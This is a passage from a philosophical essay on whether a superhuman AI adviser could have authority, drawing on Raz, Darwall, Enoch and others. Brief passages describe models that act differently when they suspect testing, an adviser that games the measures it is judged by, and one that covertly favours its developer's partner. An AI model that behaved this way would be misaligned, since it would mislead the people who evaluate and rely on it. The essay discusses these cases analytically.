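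Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, and he explained how someone who can't answer a question can still check the answers. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. If a forecaster is right about eclipse after eclipse, people can infer that she has some special way of knowing, even if they don't know what it is. The same is true of a mechanic whose repairs work. Novices can assess a superhuman adviser in this way too, provided they can eventually see whether its answers were right.

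### Proofs, wars and constitutions

People can sometimes check an answer at once. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

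Nobody had to defer to Claude's judgment to accept the result, although that judgment had helped to find the proof. Mathematicians had to trust the checking software and make sure that the theorem it checked really was the Riemann hypothesis, but they could do both without knowing anything about Claude's record or motives. So the case for treating an AI as an authority is weakest where people can most easily show that it is better than they are.

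We can't check advice about a war in this way. Suppose an adviser tells a government not to send troops to defend an ally, and the ally loses a province. The adviser may say that sending them would have started a much larger war. Nobody will ever find out whether it would have. Advice about a constitution is even harder to check, because a constitution's effects take generations to appear, and by then they have mixed with the effects of everything else that has happened. People also disagree about what would count as success. Some might judge a constitution by how long it lasts, and others by how easily citizens can change it.

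An excellent record on questions people can check is some evidence of good judgment on other questions, but it may not be strong evidence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A likely cause is that developers train these systems with reinforcement learning, which rewards success and works best where a computer can check for it, as in mathematics and programming.

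Recent tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found the same unevenness. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results count against present systems, but tests like these might not reveal a superhuman judge of philosophy. If people decide which scores are right, a system that judges better than they do will lose marks when it disagrees with them.

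*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems should earn trust through demonstrable competence, honest intellectual habits and falsifiability, meaning that people can show when a system is wrong. A leak detector can easily meet that standard, but an adviser on constitutions could meet it only for parts of its advice, such as a prediction that a voting rule will produce coalition governments.

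### How long a record must be

Even when every mistake is visible, people may need a very long record to rule out rare ones. Suppose an adviser fails once in every 1,000 cases, and the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. This falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 cases:

0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.05

People who have seen 3,000 independent cases without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, there would be no failures in 3,000 cases at most about one time in twenty. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three, because after *n* cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 divided by *n*. If there is one failure, people need about 4,700 cases to reach the same conclusion.

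Tom would need nearly 58 years to reach 3,000 weekly doses, though a hospital with 3,000 patients could observe that many in a week. A government that decided once a year whether to go to war would need 3,000 years to make as many decisions. It could share records with other governments, but their decisions would be neither independent of one another nor very similar.

People don't always need so much evidence, since the adviser only has to be better than they are. If governments decided wrongly about war one time in three, eight correct recommendations in a row would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the adviser errs less often than they do. But it would still be difficult to establish that all eight were correct.

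The longer record is necessary when a rare failure could outweigh all the ordinary successes. Suppose a city asks an AI adviser each day how to set its sluice gates. On ordinary days the advice saves £1,000 compared with the engineers' own decisions, but on one day in 10,000 it causes a £20 million flood that the engineers would have prevented. Over 10,000 days the city would, on average, save about £10 million and lose £20 million, so it would do better to rely on its engineers. Yet there is a 74 per cent chance that the first 3,000 days will pass without such a flood, and a city that had seen only savings for those eight years would conclude that the adviser was better.

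The calculation also overstates the evidence for the adviser, because it treats all days as alike. A great storm, unlike a shower, may involve blocked roads, broken sensors and combinations of events that the system has never encountered. A minister who has found an AI reliable on thousands of small budget questions faces the same problem when she asks it how to handle a run on the banks. Those thousands of cases may not even be independent, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake in the same circumstances. And when developers replace the model, much of the record is about the old one.

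### Tests and persuasion

A record from testing is useful only if the adviser behaves the same way in real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that recent models often suspect that they are being tested. A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, so 3,000 successful tests may show only that it does well when it thinks somebody is checking. Records from real use avoid some of this problem, but people can't safely collect them for decisions where one failure would be a disaster.

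The adviser may also talk people into trusting it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An adviser this persuasive could still be right, and people would lose out if they ignored good advice because it was well put. But if a bad adviser could have convinced them just as easily, their feeling convinced is no evidence that this one is good, just as the opinions of the guru's followers are no evidence that he is right.

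Both problems bear on Raz's dependence thesis, which requires directives to be based on reasons that apply to the subject. An adviser might change its behaviour during tests, or press people to trust it, because it serves its maker's aims or some aim of its own, and its results might not reveal this. Suppose two artificial heart valves work equally well for most patients, and in those cases an adviser always recommends the one made by its developer's business partner. These patients live as long as they would with an impartial adviser, so survival records wouldn't show the bias. But the partner's profits give patients no reason to choose its valve, and the same bias could harm them if the partner released a worse one. Someone would have to compare recommendations across many patients or look inside the system to find the bias.

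### Judging a mind unlike one's own

Rost argues that these difficulties all arise because theories of authority rest on "cognitive comparability", the assumption that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar minds. Nobody needed to state this assumption while all rulers were human. Rawls's demand that citizens be able to understand their rulers' reasons depends on it, and so does Raz's test, because people who judge an authority by its results must be able to judge those results.

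The natural reply is that judging results takes much less ability than producing them. A chess player can tell that a computer has beaten her without understanding its moves, and villagers can see whether their valley has flooded. Rost accepts that this works when the difference in ability is moderate. Few voters could run a central bank, but they can find out whether it has met its inflation target. He thinks the reply weakens as the gap widens, because a far superior system may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. It could also predict which measures people will use to assess it and act to score well on them.

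Better measures may not solve this, because people would need to know whether the new measures capture what they care about. Suppose ministers judge a health adviser by the length of hospital waiting lists. It could shorten the lists by recommending that doctors refer fewer patients. The ministers might notice this and count deaths instead, but a sufficiently capable adviser could find tricks that they wouldn't notice. In the worst case, Rost argues, only the system could assess whether the measures were adequate.

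Rost had in mind a superintelligence with power to govern, and a superhuman adviser in a single field is easier to assess. The adviser can affect the world only if people act on its recommendations, and they can choose how to measure the results and collect the data themselves. They can also find out what would have happened without it. If a hospital randomly assigns patients to the adviser's dose or their doctor's and counts strokes and serious bleeds in each group, it can learn which is better without understanding how the adviser chose any particular dose.

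Rost suggests restricting an AI's authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes. Raz's knowability condition supports a similar restriction, since an adviser has no authority where proper inquiry couldn't show that it is better. The restriction would leave Tom's doses within the adviser's authority but exclude most advice on constitutions, because a country can't randomly assign half its people to each of two constitutions and compare the outcomes.

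## Decisions that people should make for themselves

Step 4 of the argument for obedience is that, on the matters in question, deciding well matters more than deciding for oneself. This is plausible for choosing a dose of warfarin, but much less so for choosing a career, a city or friends. Under Raz's independence condition, the adviser has no authority over matters where deciding well is less important than deciding for oneself. People can still ask for advice on such matters and learn from it, but they have no duty to follow it.

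Raz did not list the matters that his independence condition exempts from authority. The book chapter *Raz's "Service Conception" of Authority* interprets the condition as giving priority to living "by one's own lights", and concludes that Raz raised the question of authority's limits but did not answer it. His account of autonomy is the best guide to where he might have drawn those limits.

### Making one's own life

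In *The Morality of Freedom* Raz held that being part author of one's own life takes certain mental abilities, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. An adviser that only recommends can leave a person with all three, but these conditions only make autonomy possible. To live autonomously she also has to make her own choices, and she makes very few if she simply carries out the adviser's.

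A person's choices also change what she has reason to do. Suppose a student is deciding between teaching physics and making pots. After ten years as a potter, she will have reasons to care about glazes and kilns that she would never have had as a teacher, and how well her life goes will depend partly on how her pots turn out. An adviser can predict which career would suit her, but some of the reasons relevant to the choice will exist only after she has committed herself.

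There may also be no better career for the adviser to find. Raz thought that many worthwhile options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and yet they are not equally good. We can test whether two careers are equal by improving one slightly. If they were exactly equal, a pay rise of £500 a year for teachers would make teaching the better choice. If it wouldn't, they were not equal to begin with. When two careers are incommensurable, even a superhuman adviser can't choose better than the student, so it fails the normal justification thesis, and the independence condition isn't needed to rule out its authority over her. The condition is needed when the adviser would choose better, as the government psychologists would choose better friends for Alf.

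### What a better adviser changes

Some choices are valuable only if people make them for themselves. If Alf spends time with Maya because the psychologists told him to, and would drop her if they changed their minds, she is hardly his friend. The psychologists could introduce them without harm, because Alf could then find out whether he likes her. Careers are like this to a lesser degree. Plenty of people do well in a job that a parent chose for them, though some never come to think of it as theirs. If the adviser had also shaped what they wanted, their satisfaction would be poor evidence that the job was a good choice.

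People can also build an ability by choosing for themselves. If Alf befriends a man who borrows money and disappears, he may get better at spotting such people. A better adviser weakens this reason for Alf to choose for himself, just as a navigation app reduces drivers' need to read maps. But some reason remains, because Alf may value understanding people for its own sake, and he will need the ability whenever the adviser is unavailable or he has to decide whether to trust it.

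Other choices express a relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing a present for a parent. Following a friend's instructions might lead to a more suitable gift, but it may matter more that the giver chooses it. A mother values a scarf from her son partly because he thought about what she would like. He shows more care if he asks an adviser whether wool is likely to irritate her skin, but if he has the adviser choose, order and wrap the present, she learns very little about him from it, however skilled the adviser is.

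So a better adviser mostly leaves the value of deciding for oneself unchanged but increases what one loses by doing so, up to a limit. Suppose the son chooses a good present six years in ten. An adviser that was right nine years in ten would give his mother three more good presents a decade, and a perfect one would give her four. If choosing the presents himself is worth more than four extra good presents a decade, no adviser will have authority over what he buys, however good it becomes. Tom, relying on his own judgment, also gets his warfarin dose right six times in ten, so a perfect system would improve his accuracy by just as much. But his mistakes can cause a stroke, and he gains practically nothing by choosing the dose himself.

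### When the two values have no common measure

This calculation assumes that someone can compare four better presents with the value of choosing the presents herself. Placani objects that people often can't make such comparisons. If deciding well and deciding for oneself have no common measure, a person may be unable to tell whether an adviser satisfies the independence condition. The adviser would then fail Raz's knowability condition, which requires that she be able to know it has authority over her.

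In his 2006 essay, Raz replied that this difficulty rests on a false assumption that the two concerns are unrelated. The student's wish to choose her own career, for instance, is connected with her wish to have a career that is good for her. Placani answers that a connection between two values doesn't make them comparable. In the end Raz conceded that the two concerns often may not be comparable, and that in such cases "whether one is then subject to authority is undetermined", a result he called uncomfortable.

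Better judgment can't resolve the student's uncertainty if neither of the two values is weightier, because there is then no weightier value to identify. If one were weightier and she merely didn't know which, a superhuman adviser might know and could tell her.

A defender of Raz can reply that values people cannot compare in close cases may still be easy to compare in lopsided ones. Tom's interest in choosing his own dose is trivial beside the risk of a stroke, and people can see this without a common scale. Placani's objection therefore does not undermine the system's authority over doses. It is most troubling for choices like a career, a place to live, or whether to have heart surgery before or after a daughter's wedding.

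Even there, the defender could read the condition strictly, as requiring that conforming to reason *be* better than deciding for oneself. If neither is better, the adviser does not meet the condition and so has no authority. Raz did not go that far, but the reading fits his view that authority, unlike independence, needs a justification. On either reading, step 5 of the argument for obedience has a problem. If reason favours neither deferring nor choosing for herself, the student is not irrational when she overrides the adviser, even if she agrees that its choice of career is better.

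### Deferring about right and wrong

When the student and the son choose badly, they mostly harm themselves, or do minor harm to people who love them. Moral decisions can harm other people far more, yet many philosophers think people should be slowest to defer on these decisions. Moral deference means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it. Davia and Palmira compare two cases in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*. Luc relies entirely on an expert about a question of geography, and nobody minds. John comes to believe that eating meat is permissible solely because Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, says so, and that seems suspicious.

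Sarah McGrath argued that this contrast is a puzzle for moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If such facts exist, some people presumably know more of them than others do, so it is odd that the rest should not defer to those people. She suggested that a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and that someone who merely defers doesn't grasp those reasons.

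Alison Hills develops this thought into an account of moral understanding. A child can know, because her mother told her, that she mustn't steal from a friend. If she also understands why, she can explain it to her brother and work out for herself that she shouldn't copy the friend's homework either. Hills thinks nobody can hand over this ability ready-made. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), a survey of the debate, she also considers whether trusting others on moral matters damages a person's character.

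Another worry, about moral worth, starts from Kant's view that morality requires people to act because of their duty and not merely in line with it. As *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* puts the objection, someone who does the right thing simply because she was told to is not acting from duty. But the paper distinguishes deferential testimony from cooperative testimony and argues that the cooperative kind can give people moral understanding.

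Few of these critics think that people should never defer. Hills allows that a person probably has most reason to defer in some situations. Roger Crisp, in *Moral testimony pessimism* (2014), suggests that relying on moral testimony may show a lack of full autonomy, but accepts that a virtuous person will properly rely on others' views on some morally charged occasions. Howell, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), thinks that deferring may always be second best, because people develop virtue by practising it, but that they should perhaps almost always defer anyway, because otherwise they risk acting impermissibly.

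The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) argues that knowing something is wrong without understanding why is less than ideal, but that ignoring reliable testimony doesn't by itself improve a person's understanding. Matheson, in *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, adds that deference seems to be a necessary part of moral education, since it gives people true moral beliefs from which they can develop understanding.

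### The argument from risk

The strongest defence of moral deference starts from the people a mistake would wrong. Enoch (2014) argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* that everyone has a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal. If someone else's moral judgment is more reliable than mine, I run a smaller risk by following it. So deferring is sometimes permissible, sometimes admirable and sometimes required.

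Suppose Priya manages a care home where residents with dementia often ask where their husband or wife is, when that person died years ago. Each time, she has to decide whether to tell them. Telling them can cause fresh grief for nothing, but keeping it from them can deceive someone who had a right to know. Suppose also that she decides wrongly in 20 cases out of 100 and that an AI adviser would do so in 5. She may gain some moral understanding by relying on herself, but she wrongs 15 more people in every hundred than she would by following the adviser.

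Her critics could reply that other things are not equal, because she loses understanding by deferring. But she can follow the advice this afternoon and spend the evening working out why it was right, with the adviser's help if she likes. She can't recover the moral worth of having acted on reasons she understood at the time. That is a real loss, but it is hard to believe that a resident should suffer so that she can avoid it. Deferring also doesn't show that she cares less about morality, since she may defer because she is anxious not to hurt anyone.

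Enoch also tries to explain why deference still seems "fishy". Moral judgments often come with emotions about particular things. We want Priya to be moved by the old man's grief itself, not only by a wish to do whatever is right. If she knows only that the adviser recommends silence, she may have that wish without being moved by his grief. Enoch thinks any evidence that shows an act is wrong without showing why causes the same unease, and that the unease extends to normative questions outside morality. Matheson disagrees, and finds nothing wrong with deferring on etiquette or logic.

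Davia and Palmira suggest another explanation. People are suspicious of moral deference, they argue, because they think the person is deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than he is. That would fit the case of John and Stephanie. It would also mean that the suspicion should disappear when the adviser is clearly a better judge.

It is difficult to establish that the adviser errs less often than Priya. Nobody can check a moral adviser's record as a hospital checks a record of doses, and Enoch's argument depends on Priya's best estimate of the risk. If she thinks there is an even chance that the adviser errs in 5 cases in 100 and an even chance that it errs in 45, she should expect 25 errors, more than her own 20. The duty to minimise risk would then require her to rely on herself. She might have better evidence of the adviser's reliability on part of the question, such as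 how often residents remember the news an hour later, and could defer on that part alone.

### Advisers that ask questions

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that designers should build AI moral advisers to inspire people rather than command them. They illustrate the difference with two colleagues considering a walk. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining and have her take his word for it, or he can point at the window and let her see for herself. An authority machine would tell a diner to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak. An inspiration machine might ask why someone would choose the pizza, or remark that the diner's reasoning resembles a well-known moral principle, and leave her to decide.

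Some proposed advisers would make moral decisions on their own for people to follow. Others would recommend whatever fits the values that the user enters. Landes and colleagues count both as authority machines, and object that the second kind never prompts users to question their values. Raz would also object to the second kind, because on his view reasons are facts, and an adviser that works faithfully from a bigot's values is not basing its recommendations on the reasons that apply to him. Landes and colleagues prefer a "Socratic" adviser, an idea from Lara and Deckers (2020), which supplies facts, points out contradictions and asks users to justify what they say.

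The case for making moral decisions oneself rests partly on the familiar drawbacks of deference. It also draws on Iskra Fileva's argument that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment, because those who defer free-ride on others' work of finding and correcting moral mistakes. If everyone in a country deferred to one adviser on moral questions, nobody would be left to notice its mistakes.

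They also argue that people can learn from a source they have no grounds to trust, which helps with the problem of checking the adviser. Sonja, a biologist, has a running joke with Rahij. Whenever they meet, one of them says, "I read your new paper, you really messed up the stats." One day Rahij makes the joke, and Sonja thinks back over her draft and finds a real mistake that he knew nothing about. In the same way, a user can benefit from a Socratic adviser's questions before anyone has shown that its moral judgment is good.

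This works only within the limits of the user's own abilities, as Landes and colleagues acknowledge. If a superhuman adviser sees something about Priya's residents that she could not work out in a month of questioning, she can benefit from its judgment only by taking its word. Questions can also steer people towards an answer, as "Are you sure you want the steak?" does. A system that can out-argue debate champions could probably lead most people to its own answer while they felt that they were thinking for themselves.

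Their conclusion also depends on their aim, which is for advisers to bring about what they call moral enhancement, an improvement in people's motives. By that standard, someone who does the right thing on an adviser's instructions has not improved. Enoch's argument concerns the people Priya might wrong, and it makes little difference to them whether her motives have improved. If she has a week, a good adviser might question her until she understands the case, but if the resident is standing in front of her in tears, it should say what it thinks she ought to do and discuss the reasons later.

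### How much the condition exempts

The condition exempts a good deal of private life from an adviser's authority. Choices about friends, partners, presents, faith and the general direction of a career lose much of their value when somebody else makes them. The exemption covers the choice itself, but not every question that bears on it. The student can choose pottery for herself, but she would be foolish to ignore a reliable warning that the clay dust will damage her lungs.

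Deciding which matters to keep in her own hands is a large part of how a person makes her life her own. Some people would leave that decision to the adviser, since it may judge this better than they do too. But if the independence condition protects anything, it should protect this decision, at least where the person would bear the consequences of a mistake.

When a decision's consequences fall on others, the case for exempting it from authority is usually weaker. A bail judge has almost no claim to decide by her own judgment whether a defendant goes to jail. She makes the decision as part of her office, not to shape her own life, so any satisfaction she takes in it counts for little against the defendant's liberty. The same is true of a minister who must decide whether to evacuate a valley. If an adviser lacks authority over these decisions, there must be another reason, perhaps about who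 is entitled to make them.

A decision can remain a person's own even when the stakes for other people are high. Suppose an adviser correctly tells a healthy man that a stranger will die without one of the man's kidneys, and that donating it is the best thing he could do. Most people think the choice is still his. Likewise, a student who becomes a potter instead of a surgeon leaves some patients without her help, but on most views she does not wrong them. A strict utilitarian would disagree, and would leave people far fewer decisions to make for themselves.

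Enoch's argument explains the difference because it concerns the risk of doing wrong, not just the risk of a worse outcome. On that view, the exemption shrinks as a person's choice becomes more likely to wrong someone. The woman with the failing heart valve may put off her operation until after her daughter's wedding, and the adviser has at most a doubtful claim to overrule her. But if she also plans to drive forty guests there in a coach, and the adviser warns her that she could faint at the wheel, she can't dismiss the warning by saying that it is her own life.

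## Whether good advice creates a duty to obey the adviser

Tom gains almost nothing by choosing his own dose of warfarin, and the system chooses far better than he does, so he clearly has a good reason to take the dose it recommends. But step 5 of the argument for obedience is that the adviser's recommendations bind us, so Tom would also need to have a duty to take it. Raz thought that what a legitimate authority requires becomes a duty "even where previously it was merely something one had sufficient reason to do". Several critics accept that people often have excellent reason to follow a better judge, but deny that this gives them a duty to obey.

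### The financial adviser

The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall based his objection on the example of an ordinary financial adviser, which McBride (2011) examines closely in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. A man wants to provide for his retirement for his own sake, not because he owes it to anyone. He would do better by following a financial expert's directives than by choosing his own investments, and he doesn't care enough about choosing them to outweigh this benefit. The expert therefore seems to pass Raz's test. Suppose she tells him to move his money into a certain fund, but he leaves it where it is and loses £20,000. He has been foolish, but he hasn't wronged her. Darwall's point is that her expertise let her advise him but gave her no standing to order him to act.

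The example is awkward for Raz because he wrote in 1986 that anyone who exercises authority appeals for compliance, and that this appeal makes sense because it invokes a duty to obey. McBride points out that people can therefore find the example convincing without accepting Darwall's theory of authority.

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) objects that the normal justification thesis offers "reasons of the wrong kind". Suppose a rich man offers £1,000 to anyone who admires him. The offer is a reason to want to admire him, but it doesn't make him admirable. Similarly, the client would gain by treating his adviser as someone entitled to command him, but that doesn't give her the right to command him. On Darwall's view, a person with authority can make demands and hold others accountable for meeting them. If someone is standing on your foot, you can demand that he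 get off and hold him accountable if he refuses. Darwall thinks that no fact about how well things would turn out can by itself give someone this authority.

In a similar case from Thomas Christiano, George would do the most good by obeying the Nazis. For example, they might shoot more hostages each time he refused an order. He may have strong reason to do what they say, and might even act better by treating their orders as binding, but nobody thinks the Nazis have legitimate authority over him. The case shows that obedience can be beneficial for reasons unrelated to good judgment, including threats. Raz could answer that the Nazis' orders ignore George's reasons, contrary to the dependence thesis. But that thesis describes how authorities ought to decide, while the normal justification thesis is supposed to show who has authority. Raz could also appeal to his later view that satisfying the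 normal justification thesis isn't always enough.

Another of Darwall's examples, closer to AI, is an alarm clock that plays a recorded voice saying "You must get out of bed now!" The sleeper might do well to treat this as an order, but Darwall denies that the recording excludes his reasons for staying in bed, or that anyone could blame him for disobeying a clock. In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas (2011) defend Raz by arguing that a life coach who orders a client up at seven can have practical authority over him, and they see no reason why an alarm clock couldn't have it too. In their view, people resist this conclusion partly because they rarely know what is best for other adults. If a teacher knew exactly what was best for her adult student, and he had good grounds to believe she did, they think it would be natural to call her an authority he ought to follow,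 whether or not anyone should blame him for refusing.

But if blame is irrelevant, it is unclear that the teacher has anything more than excellent advice to give, and Darwall never denied that people ought to follow excellent advice. Star and Delmas also consider a stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about you and arrives with a life-changing instruction. They say he lacks authority because you have no good grounds for trusting him, as you would for trusting a coach you had hired. To test this explanation, suppose a superhuman AI system with a superb public record sends you an unsolicited order to change your pension fund. You have good grounds for trusting it, yet it seems to have no more right to give you orders than the stranger has. So the coach's authority may depend partly on having been hired by you.

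### Raz's replies

Raz agreed in 2010 that the financial adviser has no practical authority over her client, but denied that this refutes his account. Part of his answer was that a duty to do what an authority requires need not be a duty owed to the authority. A driver who ignores a speed limit may break a duty without wronging the minister who set the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between the power to impose duties and a right to rule, which subjects would violate by disobeying. So the client might still have a duty to follow the advice, even though ignoring it would not wrong the adviser. In 1986, however, Raz had written that legitimate authorities "are owed a duty of obedience".

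This reply works better for the driver than for the client. The driver can owe it to other road users to keep to the limit, but the client wants a pension only for his own sake, so any duty to follow the adviser is presumably one he owes to himself. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right...*, argues that when we say someone owes it to himself to do something, we usually mean only that it is in his interest. Himma thinks that if people do have duties to themselves, these probably extend only to avoiding great harm. Tom might then have a duty not to risk a stroke, but the client would have no such duty to avoid a mediocre fund.

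Raz's answer also depends on what the adviser knows, which is only that *if* her client is to invest in a pension fund, he should choose this one. To tell him to invest, she would also have to know whether he has better uses for the money, such as paying for his brother's operation. Once she has told him which fund to choose and he believes her, he knows this as well as she does. She no longer judges the matter better than he does, so she no longer passes the test. She has only theoretical authority, so he should believe her because she is an expert, but he has no duty to obey her.

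A superhuman adviser might know enough about a client's life to leave out the "if", but the rest of the reply would still apply to it. The warfarin system knows the right dose before Tom does, but he knows it too once he reads "4 milligrams" on the screen and believes it. Raz concluded that the normal justification thesis is not met when the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it expresses an expert's view of what is good to do, provided that the view doesn't depend on the expert's giving the instruction. On this account the system has no practical authority over Tom, though it appeared to pass the test when we compared his results with and without it.

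Raz made exceptions for instructions that coordinate people or settle where a vague boundary lies. Suppose 800 cars must leave a valley before a flood arrives in 90 minutes, and each of its two bridges can carry 400 cars an hour. If everyone heads for the same bridge, the last cars will need two hours. An AI system tells cars with odd number plates to use the north bridge and the others to use the south, and they all get out in about an hour. An odd number plate is a reason to go north only because the system gave that instruction and other drivers will follow it, so no driver could have worked out that reason beforehand.

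If Raz's reply is right, step 5 fails for most of what a superhuman adviser would be good at, such as diagnosing illnesses and predicting floods. But the reply has odd consequences. The adviser seems to keep her authority over people who distrust her and lose it over those who trust her, because a client who hears her and doesn't believe her still knows less than she does. McBride's reconstruction makes this less strange by emphasising what the client is *able* to know. McBride also notices that, by the same reasoning, the normal justification thesis wouldn't make the financial expert even a theoretical authority. And Raz's exemption for the expert pharmacologist implies that the government's authority over everyone else on drug safety comes partly from superior expertise. His reply would require that authority to come from something else, such as the need for a common standard.

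### Being right and being in charge

In his main argument, Himma imagines a guide who is never wrong about what morality requires and tells people to do only what it requires. We would be obliged to do everything she told us, but we would have the same obligations if she kept quiet, because they come from the moral principles she is repeating. The argument doesn't depend on anyone learning from her. If she told a man not to steal a car and he stole it, he would have wronged the owner, but it would be strange to charge him with a further offence of disobeying her.

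Himma explains coordination in the same way. Someone who drives on the wrong side of the road does wrong because she endangers people keeping to the side the authority chose. The authority's choice matters morally only because people follow it. On this view, even the evacuation system creates no duty to obey it, though a driver with an odd number plate who crowds onto the south bridge still wrongs the people he delays.

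None of this makes it irrational to let someone else's judgment replace one's own. Himma thinks that patients can often benefit from a doctor's advice and keep their autonomy by giving the advice great weight. But he allows that a person might be justified in treating advice as final if she knew that she was hopeless at judging her own interests, or that the adviser was sincere and infallible about them. A superhuman adviser may come close to that standard, but it still wouldn't have a right to rule anyone, just as a doctor doesn't gain a right to command a patient who is justified in treating the doctor's advice as final.

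Himma makes a related point about governments by comparing two imaginary countries. In Coercia, the officials always enact exactly what reason requires, but they think their subjects belong to an inferior race and ignore everything they say. The subjects would overthrow them if they could. In Consentia, the elected officials judge no better than anyone else, but they listen to citizens, who can remove them. Raz's test seems to favour Coercia, while most people would say that only Consentia has a legitimate government. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of good judgment, because racism and force could make the Coercian regime illegitimate by themselves. An AI adviser that despises nobody and compels nobody has neither fault, so the infallible guide is a better test case for a superhuman adviser. She also acquires no right to be obeyed, and David Estlund would explain this by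 calling the inference from expertise to such a right an "expert/boss fallacy".

Hershovitz (2011), in *The Role of Authority*, objects to any service conception. He denies that authority has a characteristic function, and argues that even if it had one, being able to perform it would not be enough to give someone authority. He looks instead at the roles people occupy, such as chef, teacher and parent. To justify a chef's authority, we have to justify the practice of running a kitchen with a chef in charge. If a customer who cooks better than the chef walks into the kitchen and starts giving orders, the staff might learn something from her, but they have no duty to obey because she has no role there. In *The Authority of Law* (2011), Hershovitz suggests that the point of authority may be to create relationships of accountability rather than to help people act on their reasons.

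On this approach, an AI system could acquire authority only if people had a justified practice that gave it a role. Its accuracy would count in favour of such a practice, but people would also want to know who answers for its mistakes and how they can appeal. A hospital would not settle these questions merely by buying an excellent system.

### What Adams adds to Raz's test

The critics explain why superior judgment isn't enough without agreeing on what else authority needs. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, keeps Raz's test and adds to it. Adams starts from what happens when one person commands another. An adviser invites someone to act on what he says, and leaves her to judge whether it is good enough. A commander demands that she defer. This places her below him and makes her vulnerable to his mistakes and to his ill will. Adams argues that such a relationship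 is justified only if it meets four conditions:

- **Duty.** The subject already has a duty important enough to override her right to decide for herself.
- **Precedence.** She is more likely to fulfil that duty by following the commands than by following her own judgment. This is essentially Raz's test.
- **Acceptance.** The person giving the commands understands that he has authority and takes responsibility for using it.
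- **Trustworthiness.** He is competent, and committed to acting for the right reasons, to a degree that matches how vulnerable she would become by deferring.

In Adams's main example, you are hiking with a friend who is a doctor. Far from any phone signal, you find unconscious hikers with critical injuries. You already have a duty to help them, your friend knows much better than you how to help, and she takes charge responsibly and means well. When she tells you to press on a wound, you must do it whether or not you agree. If she mainly wanted to study hiking injuries, you could reject her demand for deference, however skilled she was, and would do better to treat what she said as possibly useful information.

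Under the duty condition, the financial adviser has no authority over her client, because he has no duty to build up the best pension he can. Adams notes that critics of Raz had worried about falling under the authority of personal trainers, cooking instructors and even reliable computers, and the condition rules out most such cases. It can be desirable to follow someone who has no right to demand it, just as it can be desirable to let an interior designer redecorate your living room, though she may not start unless you agree. Consent has a larger role here than in Raz's theory, because a person can create the necessary duty by agreeing to obey, as an employee does.

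The acceptance condition is harder to defend. If your friend gave perfect instructions but refused to take any responsibility, you would still have to press on the wound, since otherwise the hiker might bleed to death. Adams can agree, because he distinguishes being required to do something from someone having the standing to require it. In his example, a government takes no responsibility for its citizens. They may still be required to store industrial chemicals as its rules specify, but only because the rules are a good guide to safe storage. Similarly, you would owe it to the hiker to do what your friend said, though she would have no right to your obedience.

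### Orders and thermometer readings

These accounts all assume that the adviser has told someone to do something. A thermometer reading of 39°C gives a parent reason to ring the doctor, but it isn't an instruction to ring. "Take 4 milligrams" on a screen is worded as an order, but whether it is one depends on how the words give Tom a reason to take that dose.

David Enoch, whose defence of moral deference would have Priya follow a more reliable adviser, distinguishes three ways of giving people reasons: epistemic, triggering and robust (*Giving Practical Reasons*, 2011). A friend who tells you that the milk is sour gives you a reason epistemically, by pointing out one you already had. A shop that raises its prices triggers a reason to buy less. In Jotwell's summary, such a fact supplies a premise for an existing principle, such as never spending so much that you can't pay the rent. When a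 colleague asks you to read her draft, her request seems to create a reason you didn't have before. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving, and in a Hebrew article, *Authority and Reason-Giving* (2018), he argues that we should understand authority as a special case of it.

Most advice from AI systems gives reasons epistemically, as a thermometer does. The number on Tom's screen is only evidence of the right dose, however the system words it. If the number rests on a mistake, it gives him no real reason to act. The same is true of the gout patient's diagnosis, but a parent's order to go to bed gives the child a real reason even if it rests on a mistake.

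The evacuation system also triggers reasons. Once most drivers are following its instructions, a driver with an odd-numbered plate has reason to go north, because he already had reason to avoid the crowded bridge. But a false rumour could have the same effect if enough people believed it. Wolff's passenger on the sinking ship likewise followed the captain only because everyone else did. An output can therefore change what people ought to do without being a directive that anyone has a duty to obey.

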